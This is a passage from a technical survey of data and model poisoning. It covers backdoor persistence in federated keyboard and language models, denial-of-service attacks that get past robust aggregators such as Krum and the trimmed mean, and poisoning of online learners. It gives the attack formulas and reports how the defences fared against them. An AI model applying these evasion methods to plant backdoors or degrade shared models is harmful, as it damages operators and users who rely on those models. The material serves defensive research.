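| Skin colour, Neurotoxin | 70 | 105 | 123 | 173 |
| Roads, ordinary attack | 18 | 63 | 124 | 159 |
| Roads, Neurotoxin | 54 | 147 | 235 | 173 |

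Neurotoxin's improvement in how long the backdoor lasted ranges from 9% to sixfold. It was generally largest for short attacks and for openings made of common words, where the ordinary backdoor disappeared almost at once. The same pattern held when the trigger was a single common word, with the ordinary backdoor lasting 32 rounds and Neurotoxin's lasting 122. With 100 clients per round and an attacker in 150 rounds, the lifetimes were 56 and 154 rounds.

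These results also bear on the dispute about clipping, because even the ordinary attack reached a success rate of 100% after 40 rounds against a server that clipped every update. Adding noise shortened the lifetime of one ordinary backdoor from 17 rounds to 13 and that of the Neurotoxin version from 70 to 41. Noise affects all parameters equally, so it probably does relatively more damage to a backdoor stored in parameters that honest clients change little. A defence that applies only the largest changes in each round, and so discards most of what Neurotoxin sends, weakened the backdoor but did not remove it.

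The attacker in these tests took part unusually often. Forty compromised updates are only about 0.2% of all the updates in the longest runs, but during the attack one participating client in ten was malicious. If an attacker controlled 1% of the clients and the server selected clients at random, a malicious client would appear in only about one round in ten. When Zhang and colleagues had the attacker take part in every second round, the lifetime of the skin-colour backdoors fell from 70 rounds to 51 with Neurotoxin, and from 17 to 11 with the ordinary attack. *DOPA* (2025) tested Neurotoxin with an attacker selected fewer than ten times in 50 rounds. The success rate was significantly lower than in the original Neurotoxin paper, but it improved when the attack window grew to 100 rounds.

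Model size may matter more than the attack method. Zhang and colleagues repeated the keyboard attack on a 120-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2. Backdoors were much easier to plant in it and faded more slowly, so Neurotoxin added little. Wang and colleagues had also found that larger image and sentiment models were easier to backdoor. Shrinking the model made the attack harder but somewhat reduced main-task accuracy.

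### Attacks and defences in 2025 and 2026

Backdoors from several recent attacks reportedly last much longer than Neurotoxin's. In *SPA* (2025), three malicious clients could take part during a 100-round window. The attack success rate then stayed above 90% for more than 900 rounds, essentially until the experiment ended. The attack trains the model to represent inputs with the trigger much as it represents genuine members of the target class. Honest clients keep training the model to recognise that class, so their updates conflict less with the backdoor.

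*Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) tested an attack that adjusts its trigger during training to make the backdoor last. The test used non-i.i.d. CIFAR-10 photographs and FLAME, a published defence against federated backdoors. Malicious clients could take part only in the first 400 rounds. After that, the new backdoor's success rate remained high, while Neurotoxin's gradually declined. An attacker targeting a phone keyboard has less freedom to adjust the trigger, because it has to be something people actually type.

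It is less clear whether frequent attacks make a backdoor last longer. In the Neurotoxin experiments, backdoors lasted longer when there were more attacking rounds. But *STAIN-FL* (2026), a study of federated surveillance systems, found that continuous poisoning produced a strong backdoor that faded quickly. Its success rate settled below 25% after 53 honest rounds, compared with 250 for occasional poisoning. In one occasional attack, the rate had not settled below 20% after 919 rounds. The two studies measure durability differently, however. A backdoor that works a fifth of the time has already failed by Zhang and colleagues' 50% threshold, but it could still be useful to an intruder who can try repeatedly.

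Defenders have to deal with several of these methods at once. *FedSurrogate* (2026) describes Neurotoxin as harder to counter with defences that look for updates of unusual size or direction. It also notes that attackers can make a backdoor more persistent by splitting its trigger among several clients.

There is less evidence about the larger language models that have replaced the LSTM in most applications. *FedGraph* (2026) still describes the effect of backdoors on federated fine-tuning, the further training of an existing language model, as underexplored. *ProtegoFed* found that such a model began to show a backdoor when about 2% of the training examples across all clients were poisoned, and that the effect was pronounced at around 10%. These clients were honest and did not multiply their updates. The study also tested GraCeFul, an existing defence that looks for poisoned examples. GraCeFul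 found a much smaller share of them when ten clients trained the model together than when one party held all the data, so the attack success rate rose.

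## Denial of service against federated image classifiers

A denial-of-service attacker wants to ruin the model and, unlike a backdoor attacker, doesn't need to preserve its ordinary predictions. If the aggregator takes a plain average, a single client can ruin the model with one very large update. Research on denial of service has therefore concentrated on how much damage an attacker can do with updates that a robust aggregator accepts. Most of the experiments use image classifiers, usually tested on MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing) and CIFAR-10.

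### Krum

Besides the median and the trimmed mean, these attacks usually have to get past Krum, the rule that keeps only the update closest to the others. Blanchard and colleagues proposed it in 2017. If there are n clients and the operator expects at most m of them to be malicious, each update gets the score

score = sum of the squared distances to its n − m − 2 nearest neighbours

and the aggregator uses the update with the lowest score. The squared distance between two updates is the sum of the squared differences over all parameters.

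Suppose seven clients send values for a single parameter, and two of them are malicious. The honest clients send 1.0, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 and 1.9, and the attackers both send 50. Each update's score is the sum of its squared distances to its three nearest neighbours. The update of 1.2 has the lowest score, 0.1² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.09. Each malicious update is at distance zero from the other, but its next two neighbours are distant honest updates, so its score is about 4,676.

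Krum has a weakness when a model has a million parameters, because a huge change to one of them adds little to the total distance. Bulyan, a later rule, addresses this weakness in two steps. It applies Krum repeatedly to select n − 2m updates, then, for each parameter, averages the selected values closest to the median. Bulyan requires at least 4m + 3 clients, so it tolerates a malicious share of just under a quarter.

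### Small shifts in every parameter

These rules rely on the assumption that an attacker must send values far from the honest ones to do harm. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that small shifts are enough if the attacker applies them to every parameter in every round.

The attacker first lets the clients it controls train honestly, then calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their results for each parameter. If all clients' data come from the same distribution, μ and σ are also estimates for the honest clients, which the attacker can't observe. Each client the attacker controls then sends μ + zσ for each parameter, with z small enough for the result to look like an honest client's.

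To choose z, Baruch and colleagues calculate how many honest clients the attacker needs on its side to form a majority:

s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − m

The brackets mean rounding down. With 50 clients, 24 of them malicious, s is 26 − 24 = 2. If two honest values lie beyond the malicious one, the malicious value is the median. The paper chooses z so that a share (n − s)/n = 48/50 = 0.96 of a normal distribution falls below it, which gives z = 1.75.

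This calculation divides by all 50 clients, although only the 26 honest clients' values follow the distribution. Dividing by 26 instead gives 24/26 = 0.923 and a z of about 1.4. At z = 1.75, the chance that at least two honest values lie further out is only about 28% for each parameter. The mistake barely weakens the attack, because if too few honest values lie beyond the malicious one, the median falls on or next to one of the highest honest values.

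To see how the median moves, suppose seven honest clients send 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, which have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, and four other clients are attackers (n = 11, m = 4). This example uses the version of the trimmed mean that averages the n − 2m = 3 values closest to the median.

| Value each attacker sends | Average | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (z = 0) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
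| 5.5 (z = 0.75) | 4.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 | 366 | 6 | 6 |

The robust rules limit the damage from the extreme value, but they let the modest shift through in full, while the average dilutes it. Sending 1,000 would move the median slightly further than sending 5.5, but an operator would easily spot a value of 1,000, and Krum would never select it. The attacker can use the small shift without knowing which rule the aggregator applies.

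Krum accepts the small shift because honest updates are scattered. For one parameter, the expected squared difference between two independent honest values is 2σ². Between an honest value and one at μ + σ, it is also σ² + σ² = 2σ². A malicious update shifted by one standard deviation is therefore about as close to the honest updates as they are to one another. If several attackers send the same update, the distance between their copies is zero, which lowers their scores below those of the honest clients.

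### What the small shifts cost

Baruch and colleagues simulated 51 clients with i.i.d. data. They first shifted every client's parameters, with no defence in place, to see how large a shift training could tolerate. A shift of half a standard deviation lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 59.6% to 28.4%, and on MNIST from 96.1% to 89.0%. They suggest that MNIST is less sensitive because the task is simple and the clients' updates soon agree, which limits how much the attacker can change. Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*, likewise warn that results on MNIST can look better than those on harder images.

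In the main test on CIFAR-10, a fifth of the clients were malicious and shifted their parameters by one standard deviation. The paper reports accuracy losses of 28% to 66%. These must be relative to the original accuracy of 59.6%, because accuracy can't fall by 66 percentage points from there. The last column of the table below converts them.

| Rule | Reported loss | Remaining accuracy |
|---|---|---|
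| Average | 28% | 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 33% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 29% |
| Krum | 66% | 20% |

The result for Krum is almost the same as when all 51 clients were shifted by one standard deviation, which left accuracy at 20.9%. One would expect this if Krum selected a malicious update in nearly every round. Even with 5% of the clients malicious, accuracy under Krum fell by a third.

Plain averaging did best, as it did with the short list of numbers, but an operator can't rely on it, because a single large update would defeat it. The attacker could also have one client send such an update while the others make the small shifts.

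### Optimising the attack

An attacker who knows the aggregation rule can try to do better than a fixed shift. In *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) treat the attack as an optimisation problem solved again in each round. The attacker works out whether each parameter of the global model would rise or fall without an attack, then looks for malicious updates that move the aggregated result as far as possible in the opposite direction. For example, if honest training would raise a parameter from 0.20 to 0.23, the attacker tries to push it below 0.20. The deviation in each round may be small, but the deviations add up over successive rounds.

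The researchers consider an attacker who controls fewer than half the clients. In the stronger version, the attacker knows every honest client's data and local model. The researchers treat this as an upper limit on the threat. In the weaker version, the attacker knows only what is on the clients it controls. The attack raised the error rate of a neural network trained on MNIST with the Krum aggregation rule from 11% to 75%. Poisoning only the data on the compromised clients had limited success.

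The mathematical guarantees for Krum, the median and the trimmed mean do not rule out such a collapse. Fang and colleagues explain that the guarantees describe how the error shrinks as the amount of data grows and ignore constant factors. An error of 1/√N and one of 100/√N, where N is the number of training examples per client, satisfy the same guarantee, but the larger error may make the model unusable.

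Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, in *Manipulating the Byzantine* (2021), reduced the optimisation to a search for a single number:

malicious update = average of the known honest updates + γ × (chosen direction)

The attacker fixes a direction in advance, such as the opposite of the honest average, then looks for the largest step γ in that direction that the aggregation rule will still accept. If the attacker doesn't know the rule, it keeps the malicious update close to the honest ones, reasoning that any robust rule must accept updates there.

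On CIFAR-10, with an attacker who saw none of the honest clients' updates, the version tailored to the aggregation rule reduced accuracy by 45.6% and the version for an unknown rule by 44.5%. Keeping the rule secret would have helped the operator very little in this experiment. The attack from *A Little Is Enough* reduced accuracy by 30.0%, and the attack by Fang and colleagues reduced it by 11.8%.

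The two studies disagree about how much Fang and colleagues' attack depends on the attacker knowing the aggregation rule. Fang and colleagues found that updates designed for one rule could also damage a model trained with another, to varying degrees. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr report no noticeable effect when the attacker doesn't know the rule. They also found the attack effective on the unevenly divided data that Fang and colleagues had generated, but weak on i.i.d. data and on highly imbalanced data. The rise to 75% error on MNIST may therefore be partly due to how the researchers divided the digits among the clients.

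### Defences against optimised attacks

Fang and colleagues adapted the RONI test for spam filters to federated learning. Before applying a robust rule, the server uses a validation dataset to find and remove the clients' models that do the most harm. Judging harm by loss worked better than counting errors. The loss-based defence, LFR, stopped attacks designed for the trimmed mean but not those designed for Krum.

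Shejwalkar and Houmansadr proposed divide-and-conquer (DnC), a defence that filters updates without validation data. It finds the direction in which the updates differ most from one another and removes a fixed share of the updates, those furthest along it. The idea is that a malicious update must deviate a lot in some direction to do much damage. On CIFAR-10, DnC lowered the greatest loss of accuracy from 36.8% with earlier robust rules to 6.1%, even against an attack designed for DnC. Its mathematical guarantee applies only to i.i.d. data. On handwriting data divided unevenly among clients, the researchers claim a substantial improvement only when the attacker can't see the honest updates.

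### Attackers with fake clients

The attacks so far require data from compromised clients, and usually a large share of all clients. Cao and Gong (2022), in *MPAF*, considered this unrealistic for a system with millions of clients and instead let the attacker create fake ones, which have no honest data. The attacker chooses a base model with low accuracy. According to *Fake or Compromised?* (2024), this is simply a model with random parameters, which classifies images about as well as guessing. In each round, every fake client sends

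fake update = λ × (base model − current global model)

where λ is a multiplier. This resembles model replacement in the keyboard attack, except that the replacement is useless and costs nothing to train.

A large enough λ again offsets the averaging. If the updates of 100 genuine clients cancel out and the attacker adds 20 fake clients, a λ of 6 moves the global model to the base model in one round. Cao and Gong report that the attack still reduced accuracy significantly when the server used robust rules or clipped large updates.

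Fake clients that all pull towards one base model send very similar updates. FoolsGold, a 2018 defence against Sybil attacks, gives less weight to clients whose updates resemble one another's. It assumes that clients controlled by one attacker share a goal, while honest clients send different updates because their data differ. Baruch and colleagues point out that the method relies heavily on the data being non-i.i.d. If honest clients hold similar data, their updates are also similar, and FoolsGold may penalise them as well.

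Another weakness of earlier attacks is that their pushes in different rounds can cancel out. Fang and colleagues' attacker chooses its direction based on each round's honest updates. If honest training would raise a parameter in one round and lower it in the next, the attacker pushes it down and then up. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2025) proposes PoisonedFL, an attack in which the fake clients keep pushing in the same direction throughout training.

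Small shifts to a parameter can add up to much more when they all have the same sign. If an attacker shifts a parameter by 0.01 in each of 100 rounds, the shifts typically add up to about 0.01 × √100 = 0.1 when their signs are random, but to 1 when their signs are the same. Honest training will undo part of this, but a robust aggregation rule that examines each round separately can't detect that the small deviations always point the same way.

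### Attackers who do not communicate

Attackers who control many real devices usually have to coordinate them by pooling the devices' information about honest updates, calculating a malicious update and distributing it. Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, argue that this traffic could expose the attackers and becomes hard to maintain at scale. For example, attackers who control a fifth of a million clients would have to coordinate 200,000 devices. In their attack, malware on each device works alone, using only the device's own data and the global models it has received.

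Each infected client trains honestly to obtain a result φ, then pushes it in the opposite direction by a distance μ. (This μ has nothing to do with the mean in the earlier attack.) In the more effective of two versions, the client sends

φ − μ × φ/‖φ‖ = (1 − μ/‖φ‖) × φ

where ‖φ‖ is the length, or norm, of φ. By the paper's definitions, φ is the client's whole trained model, even though the text calls it an update. Taken literally, the formula therefore shrinks every parameter towards zero by the same proportion. With a length of 20 and a μ of 4, each parameter would shrink by a fifth. This may explain how the attackers push together without communicating. They all start the round from the same global model, so their trained models remain nearly the same, and shrinking them moves the average in one direction.

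The attacker can't measure how widely the honest clients' models vary, so it estimates a safe μ from how much the global model has changed between past rounds. For each parameter, it takes the median change and adds four times the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the changes from their own median. If the changes were 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 2.0, the median would be 0.2 and the median absolute deviation 0.1, which gives 0.2 + 4 × 0.1 = 0.6. The result would be the same if the spike of 2.0 were even larger. The attacker then sets μ to the norm of the vector of these values, one for each parameter.

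Mouri and colleagues compared their attack with six earlier ones. The table below shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points, on CIFAR-10 with 50 clients, 20% of them malicious. Min-Max is one of Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's attacks for cases where the attacker doesn't know the server's aggregation rule. FLTrust scores clients' updates by comparing them with an update the server computes from its own trusted data.

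| Rule or defence | Accuracy without attack | A Little Is Enough | Fang's attack | Min-Max | MPAF | PoisonedFL | XFED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 86.5 | 38.9 | 72.2 | 22.1 | 76.5 | 62.4 | 76.5 |
| Median | 82.4 | 18.8 | 34.6 | 20.5 | 8.9 | 38.2 | 26.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 80.4 | 38.6 | 52.4 | 16.0 | 8.3 | 50.9 | 51.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 81.6 | 22.4 | 12.6 | 20.6 | 6.4 | 3.5 | 21.9 |
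| FoolsGold | 85.2 | 10.9 | not tested | 11.5 | 52.2 | 10.6 | 53.6 |
| FLTrust | 80.2 | 8.7 | not tested | 7.7 | 9.4 | 6.1 | 8.8 |

A loss of 76.5 points from 86.5% leaves 10% accuracy, the same as guessing among ten kinds of image. The paper claims that XFED did better than earlier attacks in almost all cases, but in four of these six rows another attack did more damage. The coordinated attacks had an advantage because their attackers could see the honest models of all the compromised clients, and Fang's attackers also knew the aggregation rule. XFED's lead was clearer against some newer defences. Against clipped clustering, which limits the size of updates and then groups them, XFED reduced accuracy by 63 points, while the other attacks tested reduced it by at most 20.

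The results in the table also support pushing the model consistently. With the trimmed mean, PoisonedFL lowered accuracy by 51 points and MPAF by only 8, although both use fake clients. Neither did much harm under Multi-Krum, however.

FoolsGold gave very uneven protection. With it in place, MPAF caused a loss of 4 points on MNIST but 52 on CIFAR-10. Clients had i.i.d. data in both tests, and FoolsGold's main assumption is doubtful in that setting. On MNIST, Mouri and colleagues also found that it worked poorly against a few attackers, better against more, and worse again against very many.

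They recommend FLTrust where the operator can collect trusted data, and Multi-Krum elsewhere if fewer than 20% of clients are malicious. FLTrust needs the trusted data to be representative. On a dataset of customer purchases, making the trusted examples more biased towards some classes reduced accuracy from 73.9% to 61.9%. An operator who chose federated learning because clients' data must stay private may not have a representative sample.

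### Hiding behind slow clients

In semi-asynchronous federated learning, the server doesn't wait for every client to finish a round. At regular intervals it combines the updates that have arrived, so a slow client's update may be based on a global model that is several rounds old. *PoiSAFL* (Pang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses this delay, called staleness, to hide malicious updates. A server that tolerates old updates has to accept larger differences between clients' updates, so a malicious update can differ from the others by just as much.

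The attacker first trains a seed model to give wrong answers. It then trains the malicious models partly to imitate the seed and partly to classify images correctly, until their loss is at most 2.5 times that of an honest model with the greatest staleness. This gets them past defences that test clients' models on trusted data and those that look for unconfident predictions. Finally, to pass similarity checks, the attacker scales each malicious model so that its distance from the global model is at most 80% of that honest model's distance.

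Pang and colleagues simulated 60 clients, 12 of them malicious, whose processing times ranged from one to six rounds. The attacker didn't know the defence or the honest clients' data. For each defence, the table gives the percentage points of accuracy lost with i.i.d. data under this attack and under the most damaging of six earlier attacks. Without an attack, accuracy was about 89% to 90% on Fashion-MNIST and 77% to 78% on CIFAR-10.

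| Defence | Fashion-MNIST, PoiSAFL | Fashion-MNIST, best earlier attack | CIFAR-10, PoiSAFL | CIFAR-10, best earlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 58.8 | 7.1 | 56.7 | 14.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 36.2 | 11.8 | 31.5 | 18.1 |
| Clipping | 12.7 | 2.3 | 15.4 | 13.7 |
| LFR | 47.8 | 0.6 | 30.1 | 18.7 |
| FLARE | 22.9 | 21.8 | 21.6 | 46.5 |

FLARE compares clients by the second-to-last layer of their networks, which PoiSAFL doesn't specifically disguise. PoiSAFL's advantage against the other defences comes partly from how often the attackers take part. They prepare their models faster than the fastest honest clients, so all 12 submit one in every round. With the simulation's processing times, only about 19 honest updates would arrive alongside them. The attackers are a fifth of the clients but send nearly 40% of the updates. In the earlier attacks, the malicious clients kept their normal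 speeds and sent just over a fifth. An operator could remove this advantage by limiting how often each client may contribute.

### Is denial of service worth the effort?

Baruch and colleagues wrote that an attacker gains no later benefit from ruining a model, and that the server will notice and respond, for example by blocking groups of clients and observing whether training improves. Their paper also uses the same small shifts to plant backdoors.

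An operator can also restore an earlier model. Baruch and colleagues allow for this by having the server return the model from whichever round scored best on test data, so the attacker must keep accuracy low throughout training. Pang and colleagues instead started their attack at round 100 of 150 on Fashion-MNIST and measured accuracy at the end. An operator who had saved the model from round 100 could have restored it and lost only the last 50 rounds of training.

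Denial of service also requires control of many clients. Most of these experiments gave the attacker about a fifth of the clients, whereas a single client planted the keyboard backdoor. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2022), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, question how much such attacks would affect deployed systems. Few attackers would acquire so many clients to cause damage that the operator may reverse within a day.

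Fang and colleagues suggest that a competitor might have a reason to degrade a federated model. Such a competitor would benefit more from a product that stays slightly worse than from one that collapses and gets repaired. *Denial-of-Service or Fine-Grained Control* (2023) proposes an attack with this aim. The attacker controls how far accuracy falls instead of doing as much damage as possible, which the paper argues is stealthier than denial of service.

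A modest loss of accuracy could well go unnoticed while a model is new, because the operator doesn't know how accurate it should be. In Mouri and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, replacing the average with the trimmed mean lowered accuracy by 6 points without any attack. Attacks on FLTrust lowered accuracy by 6 to 9 points. An operator who had just installed FLTrust might blame a loss of this size on the defence itself or on uneven data.

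Online training makes a sudden drop in accuracy easier to detect, since the operator can compare each new model with the last one. A slow decline is harder to interpret, because concept drift also lowers accuracy. To tell an attack from drift, the operator needs recent, correctly labelled test data from a source the attacker can't influence. Restoring an old model is also a weaker remedy in online training, because it discards everything learned since, including how to handle the changes that made retraining necessary.

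## Attacks spread over time on a stream of data

An attacker has to insert all the poison into a fixed dataset before training begins, but online training gives the attacker many attempts. After each update, an attacker who can see or estimate the model can tailor the next poisoned contribution to its current state. Most research on this advantage studies a single learner that receives one stream of examples. In a system with many clients, that stream corresponds to all the clients' pooled contributions, and the attacker supplies only some of them.

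### Dragging the centre of normal data

Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, analysed one of the simplest online learners, an anomaly detector that represents normal network traffic by a single point, the average of its training data. The detector flags any new data point further than a radius r from this centre and leaves it out of training. It includes every other point in the average.

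The attacker wants the detector to accept a malicious point outside the radius. The attacker sends a harmless point just inside the boundary, in the direction of the malicious one. The centre and boundary move slightly that way, so the next point can lie a little further out. The attacker repeats this until the boundary encloses the malicious point.

The speed of the attack depends on how much weight the detector gives a new point x. If the weight is always 1/n, the rule is

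new centre = old centre + (1/n) × (x − old centre)

A point at distance r moves the centre by r/n, so i such points move it by r × i/n. If the detector instead averages everything it has ever seen, starting from n honest points, each new point has less weight than the last. The total movement is then

r × (1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i)) ≈ r × ln(1 + i/n)

The table shows how many attack points this requires when n is 1,000.

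| Distance to move the centre | Fixed weight | Shrinking weight |
|---|---|---|
| r | 1,000 | 1,718 |
| 2r | 2,000 | 6,389 |
| 5r | 5,000 | about 147,000 |

The shrinking weight protects the detector well, but it also slows legitimate learning. Suppose the honest data shift by half a radius because a company installed new software. With a fixed weight of 1/1,000, the centre covers half of that shift after about 700 points. A detector that has averaged 100,000 points needs another 100,000 to do the same. Kloft and Laskov therefore consider unlimited memory impractical and suggest a large n as a compromise. With n at 10,000, an attacker needs 50,000 points to move the centre by 5r, but the detector takes about 7,000 points to cover half of an honest shift.

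A detector with limited memory can also store n actual points and drop one whenever a new one arrives. Dropping a random point gives the same result on average as the fixed weight. Kloft and Laskov treat dropping the oldest point as a similar case, but it helps the attacker more, because the attack points replace honest ones near the original centre. By the same arithmetic, moving the centre by 5r would then take about 2,700 attack points instead of 5,000. A third option is to drop the new point's nearest neighbour, which should preserve the variety of the data. In simulations with 100 stored points, the centre still moved in proportion to the number of attack points, and it moved faster than with the fixed weight when the data had many dimensions.

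These calculations assume the operator sets the radius by hand. A radius learned from the data would give the attacker a second target, as the percentile thresholds did in the process-launch detector.

They also assume that all the new data come from the attacker, which is unlikely in a system with many clients. In an earlier version of the study, Kloft and Laskov (2010) calculated the expected movement when the attacker supplies only a fraction ν of the points:

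expected movement = r × ν/(1 − ν) × (1 − (1 − (1 − ν)/n)^i)

The last factor approaches 1 as i grows, so the centre moves by at most r × ν/(1 − ν) on average, however long the attack lasts. Honest points pull the centre back harder the further it has moved, until their pull balances the attacker's. An attacker who supplies 5% of the data can move the centre by only 0.053r, and would need to supply five sixths of the data to move it by 5r.

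This limit depends on the detector continuing to accept honest points. Once the centre has moved, some honest points fall outside the radius, where they no longer pull the centre back but do cause false alarms. Kloft and Laskov therefore consider an operator who stops online training when false alarms become too frequent, and find that this also greatly reduces what the attacker can achieve. Their tests on real web traffic and exploits agreed with the calculated limits.

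### Attacking the final model or every model along the way

The current state of a classifier that learns from a stream depends on the order of the examples. In *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, Wang and Chaudhuri (2018) distinguish two settings by the attacker's goal. In the semi-online setting, the attacker cares only about the final model, as when a company trains on a stream and then releases the result. In the fully online setting, the attacker cares about every intermediate model, as when a program predicts share prices while it learns.

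Their learner is a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature of an input by a weight and assigns one of two labels according to the sign of the sum. After each example, it adjusts its weights by

new weights = old weights − η × (gradient of the loss on the example)

The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the step size η determines how far the weights move. (The full rule also includes a term that keeps the weights small.) If the stream has T examples, w is the list of weights and f(w) is the classifier's error rate, the attacker's problem is

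semi-online: maximise f(w after example T)

fully online: maximise f(w after example 1) + … + f(w after example T)

The attacker may change at most K examples and must keep every feature between −1 and 1, which rules out huge outliers. The attacker also knows the whole stream in advance, including its order.

The attacker calculates how a small change to one example would affect the weights after that example and each one that follows, then changes the example in the most damaging direction. Searching every combination of K positions would take too long, so Wang and Chaudhuri tried three shortcuts. The incremental attack repeatedly changes whichever example currently has the greatest effect. The interval attack looks for the best run of K consecutive examples. The teach-and-reinforce attack changes a group of examples at the start and spreads the rest of its changes evenly over the stream.

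The experiments used streams of 400 examples from four datasets, including emails and pairs of MNIST digits. The best of the three attacks always did more damage than flipping labels or using an attack designed for a fixed dataset. The best place for the poison depended on the goal and on how quickly the step size shrank. The interval attack chose these parts of the stream:

| Step size for example t | Semi-online | Fully online |
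|---|---|---|
| Constant | End | Start |
| Proportional to 1/√t | End | Start |
| Proportional to 1/t | Start | Start |

With a constant step size, later honest examples repair early damage, so an attacker who cares only about the final model waits until the end of the stream. If the attacker wants to damage every model produced during training, starting early affects more of them. When the step size is proportional to 1/t, the step for the first example is 100 times as large as the step for the hundredth, and later data cannot fully undo the first example's effect.

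Classifiers with this rapidly shrinking step size were the most vulnerable. This seems to contradict the result for the running centre, but the attacks began at different times. The centre had averaged 1,000 honest points before the first attack point arrived, whereas Wang and Chaudhuri's attacker could change the first examples in the stream. A learner whose step size shrinks is therefore safest if the operator can vouch for the early data.

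Wang and Chaudhuri recommend methods in which no model depends heavily on a few examples. They suggest using the average of the classifiers from the second half of the stream so far, but did not test whether this resists poisoning. Averaging would also make the classifier slower to adapt to legitimate changes in the data.

### Planning without knowing the future

An attacker on a live system can't know what honest users will send next. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, asked how much this ignorance costs. Their attacker sees each data point as it arrives, may replace it with another, and passes the result to the learner. At each step the attacker pays

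cost = λ × (how far the model is from what the attacker wants) + (how much the attacker changed the data point)

The number λ sets the relative importance of the two parts. The first part can describe a backdoor, a particular target model or a general loss of accuracy. The attacker tries to minimise the sum of all future costs, discounted by a factor γ for each step of delay.

An attacker who replaces points in a data stream faces a problem in optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system over time. The system's state is the current model and the incoming data point, and the attacker's action is the replacement point. The learner's update rule determines the next model, while the next honest point is random. The attacker uses the honest points it has already seen to estimate which ones are likely. It then plans a sequence of replacements, carries out only the first, and makes a new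 plan when the next point arrives. Engineers use the same procedure, called model predictive control, in cars and oil refineries.

In one test, honest data came from two clusters centred on −1 and +1. The learner was a clustering program that started with its two centres at −2 and +2 and would normally have moved them inwards. The attacker wanted them at −3 and +3. After 500 steps, the total costs were:

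| Attacker | Total cost |
|---|---|
| No attack | 3,643 |
| Greedy (minimises only the current step's cost) | 3,372 |
| Planning 100 steps ahead | 1,265 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,267 |
| Clairvoyant (knows all future data) | 1,256 |

The greedy attacker did poorly because it underestimated how long a change to the model lasts. Suppose the learner keeps a running average with a learning rate of 0.01, so that a shift in the average fades by 1% per step. If γ is 0.99, the attacker also values each later step 1% less than the one before. The total benefit of the shift is then about 50 times its benefit in the first step. A greedy attacker counts only the first step, so it makes changes that are far too small. The planning attacker made large changes early to move the centres quickly, then small changes to keep them in place.

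The results were similar in ten tests on real data, including medical measurements and MNIST digits. The greedy attack was only slightly better than no attack. An attack that planned 80 steps ahead did as well as the clairvoyant one in all seven tests that used it. In the other three, the researchers had time to plan only 20 steps ahead, and the attack did better than the greedy one but worse than the clairvoyant one.

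The clairvoyant attacker in the clustering test did less than 1% better than the attacker who planned ahead, so Wang and Chaudhuri's assumption that the attacker knows the future may exaggerate the threat only slightly. But the honest data in these tests always came from the same distribution, and past data would predict future data less well under concept drift. Zhang and colleagues also let the attacker alter every data point, which a few malicious clients can't do.

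The reinforcement learning attacker practised on 1,000 honest points and then used the strategy it had learned without replanning. It can learn by trial and error, without a formula for the learner's update rule. So an attacker could prepare on a copy of the system and then respond to each data point almost immediately.

### Preparing the model for a sudden collapse

The planned attacks cause visible damage early, so an operator who monitors accuracy has time to respond. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, describe an attack that avoids this early damage. For many rounds, the attacker makes the model increasingly sensitive to one particular batch of data while leaving its accuracy almost unchanged. When the model then trains on that batch, its accuracy collapses in a single step. They call this the trigger batch, but unlike a backdoor's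 trigger, it acts during training and damages the whole model.

The method relies on an approximation for how one training step changes the model's loss on other data:

change in loss ≈ −β × (V · B)

Here β is the learning rate, V is the gradient of the loss on a set of validation examples, and B is the gradient of the loss on the batch. The product V · B is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions. They normally do, so training on a batch also improves the model on other data. If β is 0.1 and the product is 0.5, the validation loss falls by about 0.05. If the attacker can move the parameters to a point where the product is −30, a step with the same learning rate raises the validation loss by about 3.

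During the preparatory phase, the attacker designs each poisoned contribution to change the model much as honest data would, which preserves accuracy, while also making V · B slightly more negative. A parameter λ controls the balance between these two goals. The phase resembles the federated attacks that keep pushing a model in one direction, but the damage appears only at the end.

Pang and colleagues simulated online learning with a network already trained on clean CIFAR-10 photographs to 83.4% accuracy. The attacker could change each pixel only slightly. Training on one ordinary batch raised accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, but after the preparatory phase, training on the same batch lowered it by 4.0 points. The table shows the points lost in the final step when the attacker also poisoned the last batch.

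| Largest change to a pixel | No preparation | Preparation for a fixed batch | Preparation while also improving the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% of the brightness range | 1.3 | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| 6% | 2.5 | 3.5 | 8.9 |
| 10% | 2.9 | 6.9 | 11.0 |

Preparation itself caused a drop of two or three points. Raising the momentum, a setting that carries part of each training step over into the next, produced somewhat larger drops. The table omits those results because an attacker who only supplies data would not control this setting.

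By default, the attacker altered every image during the preparatory phase. Pang and colleagues point out that two poisoned passes through the data after 40 clean ones amount to only 4.8% of the images the model has trained on. But an attacker who controls a few clients couldn't alter every image for two passes. When the attacker altered only 10% of the images in each batch, the final drop was 2 to 6 points.

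The collapse was much larger in federated learning, where a malicious client can edit its update directly. The server clipped updates, and the preparatory phase lasted 1,000 steps. With a clipping limit of 10, preparation reduced accuracy only to 82.1%, but one step on an unpoisoned batch then reduced it to 27.7%. The next table shows the lowest accuracy that a single poisoned batch caused without preparation, and the accuracy after preparation and one unpoisoned batch, using the value of λ that the researchers found to work well.

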